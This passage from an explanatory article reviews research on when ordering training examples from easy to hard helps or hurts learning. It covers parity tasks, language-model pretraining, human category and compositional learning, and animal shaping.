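To measure this, write ones as −1 and zeros as +1 again, and let μ be the average value of a bit. For a parity on k bits, the covariance between the label and a bit (how much they vary together) is

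μ^(k − 1) − μ^(k + 1)

if the bit is relevant, and zero if it isn't. In dense inputs μ is 0, so the covariance is zero for every bit when k is at least 2. If 1% of the bits are ones, μ is 0.98, and for a parity on five bits the relevant ones have a covariance of about 0.037.

Now suppose that only one input in a hundred is sparse. In a shuffled batch, the difference between relevant and irrelevant bits is a hundred times smaller, so detecting it takes roughly 10,000 times as many examples. A learner that starts with the sparse inputs alone has to look through only a hundred times as many examples to find enough of them. It can find them without knowing the parity by counting the ones in each input.

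Abbe and colleagues prove that putting sparse inputs first can reduce the number of training steps. If fewer than one in d⁴ inputs are sparse, where d is the number of bits, the ordered network learns in about d steps, while an unordered one needs at least on the order of d². For 100 bits, leaving out constants, that is 100 steps against 10,000. The result has several conditions:

- The parity has a fixed number of relevant bits, and at least six.
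- Training uses a version of gradient descent that caps the gradients and adds random noise to every step. Without the noise, the ordered network still provably learns, but nobody can prove that the unordered one needs longer.
- The ordered network has two layers and trains them one at a time, the first on sparse inputs and the second on all inputs. It also uses a special loss function.
- Sparse inputs are extremely rare and batches are enormous. With 100 bits, fewer than one input in 100 million is sparse, and each batch has on the order of 10¹⁶ examples.

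The theorem therefore concerns training steps, and doesn't show that ordering reduces the number of examples needed. The experiments are closer to normal practice. They used a network with four hidden layers, all trained together, on a parity of 5 bits out of 100. The number of steps rose as sparse inputs became rarer, unless those inputs came first, in which case it stayed the same. Ordering also reduced the number of examples needed, most of all when 1% of the inputs were sparse.

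When half of the inputs were sparse, putting the sparse ones first did harm. In that case, a shuffled batch already contains plenty of easy inputs, so ordering the examples adds little.

### Reordering a language model's training text

A language model usually trains on each piece of text once, so the order determines what it learns from at each stage. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models on the same text in different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the text by the age at which people typically learn its words, how common its words are, or how varied its verbs are. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters, with some further runs at 1 billion, and trained on 300 billion tokens.

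The sorted orders made training more stable in the smaller models. With random order, models of up to 160 million parameters tended to deteriorate late in training, and their loss began to rise again. The difference was small by 410 million parameters.

Sorting the examples changed accuracy in only a few areas, and sometimes lowered it. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question with a missing object by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the 410-million-parameter model. Reversing that order removed much of the benefit. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least three" by about 14 percentage points.

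These orders are a weak test of the claim about hierarchies, because a text with common words isn't necessarily a component of one with rare words. Sorting also changed when the models saw each source. The low-scoring text, which came first, included a lot of computer code, and the frequency order put medical abstracts in the middle and web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of the source.

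### People learning one rule at a time

In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022), people had to learn to use a coloured shape to locate hidden treasure. In the main version, one feature gave the horizontal position and the other gave the vertical position, but nobody told them this. Five colours and five shapes made a grid of 25 combinations. Participants got feedback on the nine combinations in one row and one column of the grid, then had to locate the treasure for the other 16 without feedback.

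One group saw the whole row and then the whole column, or the reverse, so only one feature changed at a time. The other group saw the same nine examples in shuffled order. In the first group, 47 of 58 people could place the new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 in the second. The analysis left out people who hadn't learned the training examples well enough, so these proportions are probably higher than they would be for people in general.

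The choice of examples also mattered. In another experiment, one group trained on the two diagonals of the grid, where both features change every time. In that group, 21 of 61 people succeeded, compared with about three quarters of those who trained on a row and then a column.

Standard neural networks did not benefit from seeing examples in blocks, one feature at a time. Only 1 of 58 succeeded with blocked examples, and none of 60 succeeded with shuffled ones. When Dekker and colleagues added a second set of connections that could switch off the irrelevant feature, the networks did better with blocked examples than with shuffled ones, as people do.

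Even the blocked group kept returning to both rules, because participants went through the nine examples 14 times. This is a much milder test than training a network on one task to the end and never returning to it.

### Learning in context and learning in weights

People don't always learn better when examples are grouped by category. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) starts from an earlier experiment in which people sorted items into two categories. In the rule-like version, a single feature decides the category. For example, short lines might belong to A and long lines to B. In the other version, the category depends on a combination of two features, such as length and angle, with no simple rule. People learned the rule-like version better when they saw all the items from one category before the other, and the other version better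 when the items were shuffled. Both effects were modest, and the evidence that they differ is fairly weak (p = 0.04).

Russin and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a transformer that can learn either through ordinary training, which changes its weights, or from examples in its context. In ordinary training, shuffling worked better for both versions of the task. With blocks, accuracy on category A fell while the network trained on B, which is catastrophic forgetting again. When the network learned in context, all the examples were in its input at once, so later ones couldn't overwrite earlier ones. It then did better with blocks on the rule-like task and did poorly on the other one.

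When both kinds of learning were active, in-context learning made few errors on the rule-like task, so the weights changed little. It made many errors on the task without a simple rule, which caused large changes to the weights, and shuffling the examples became the better choice.

The network's preference for blocks came from its earlier practice on 12,000 other tasks, all rule-like and all in blocks. Russin and colleagues confirmed this, so the preference isn't built into in-context learning. But two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, also did better with blocks on a text version of Dekker and colleagues' task, without any special training. This may be because ordinary writing tends to keep related examples together.

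Quick learning in context also has a drawback. When Russin and colleagues limited the network's access to earlier examples, it learned more slowly and made more errors, but it retained more once the examples were gone. Studies of human memory have found a similar trade-off.

### When a block suggests the wrong rule

Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, found a case in which blocks harmed people's learning too. Participants watched dots that were mostly yellow or mostly blue and moved mainly up or down. They pressed one key for "yellow and up" or "blue and down", and another for the other two combinations. This is a parity on two features, so neither feature alone helps. The researchers made the task harder by having fewer dots move in the main direction.

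Each of the four groups had 50 people, who did 100 training trials and then 16 hard test trials. The same orders also went to 10,000 small simulated networks each:

| Training order | People above 65% in the test | Networks above 65% in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 60% | 11.5% |
| The same difficulties, shuffled | 40% | 1.1% |
| Always hard | 30% | 0% |
| Half of the colour and direction pairs first, then the other half | 16% | 0% |

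In the last group, a participant might see mostly yellow dots at first and mostly blue ones later. While the dots are yellow, "press the first key for up" always works and colour seems irrelevant, but the same rule is always wrong for blue dots. By the end of training, nearly all the networks in this group scored above 65% on only half of the task. They never recovered, even after a thousand times as much further training on hard examples, whereas the networks from the shuffled and always-hard groups eventually caught up. Nobody has tested whether people would recover.

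Dekker and colleagues' blocks didn't have this problem because what a participant learned about colour stayed true when the shape changed. However, the networks in the dots experiment had only four hidden units, and in earlier work by some of the same researchers, going from easy to hard didn't significantly help a deep network.

### Shaping and rare rewards

Animal trainers teach complex tasks in stages, which psychologists call *shaping*. A mouse may first learn to get water from a spout and later learn that a light predicts the water. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) analyse a mathematical model of shaping in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* The learner makes a series of yes-or-no choices and gets a reward only if all of them are right. With eight choices, a learner that guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of being rewarded, and each extra choice halves that chance.

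In the composite task, each choice depends on a weighted combination of several parts. The learner has to discover both the parts and their weights. Suppose there are two parts with correct weights b₁ and b₂, and the learner starts with weights a₁ and a₂ (each pair scaled so that its squares add up to 1). Compared with learning one part by itself, learning the composite directly takes about

1 / ((a₁b₁)² + (a₂b₂)²)

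times as long. If all four weights are 0.71, this is 2, so direct training takes no longer than learning the two parts separately. If the correct weights are 0.96 and 0.28 but the learner starts with them the wrong way round, it is about 7. Learning the parts first, and then how to combine them, takes about a third of that time.

Shaping therefore helps most when the learner starts out attending to the wrong things. It doesn't make rewards common, because in this model each part also requires a full series of correct choices. Lee and colleagues also found that when they added noise to the learning of the weights, direct training sometimes failed where shaping succeeded.

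The study compared shaping only with training on the composite alone, not with training on a shuffled mixture of the composite and its parts. The model is therefore stronger evidence that training on the parts helps than that the parts must come first. It also uses a separate network for each part, which limits how much the parts can interfere with one another.

### What decides between mixing and ordering

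For a network that learns by updating its weights, shuffling is a good default if easy examples are common enough to affect each batch. In the parity experiments, ordering helped greatly when 1% of the inputs were sparse and hurt when half were. Nobody has a general formula for the fraction at which ordering stops helping, and it probably depends on how hard the other examples are.

If easy examples are rare, a teacher can put them first or include more of them in the mixture. Abbe and colleagues' experiments suggest that including more would often work as well, but adding more isn't always possible when the data are fixed.

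An order is safer if it adds harder examples without removing the easier ones. Zaremba and Sutskever's combined strategy did this, and so did the curriculum that cut the number of four-hop questions GPT-2 needed by a factor of 20. But repeating the early examples can't correct a false rule that they suggest, so they also have to show which features matter. For people and for models that learn in context, grouping examples into blocks can make a simple rule easier to notice, if the rule still holds in the next block.
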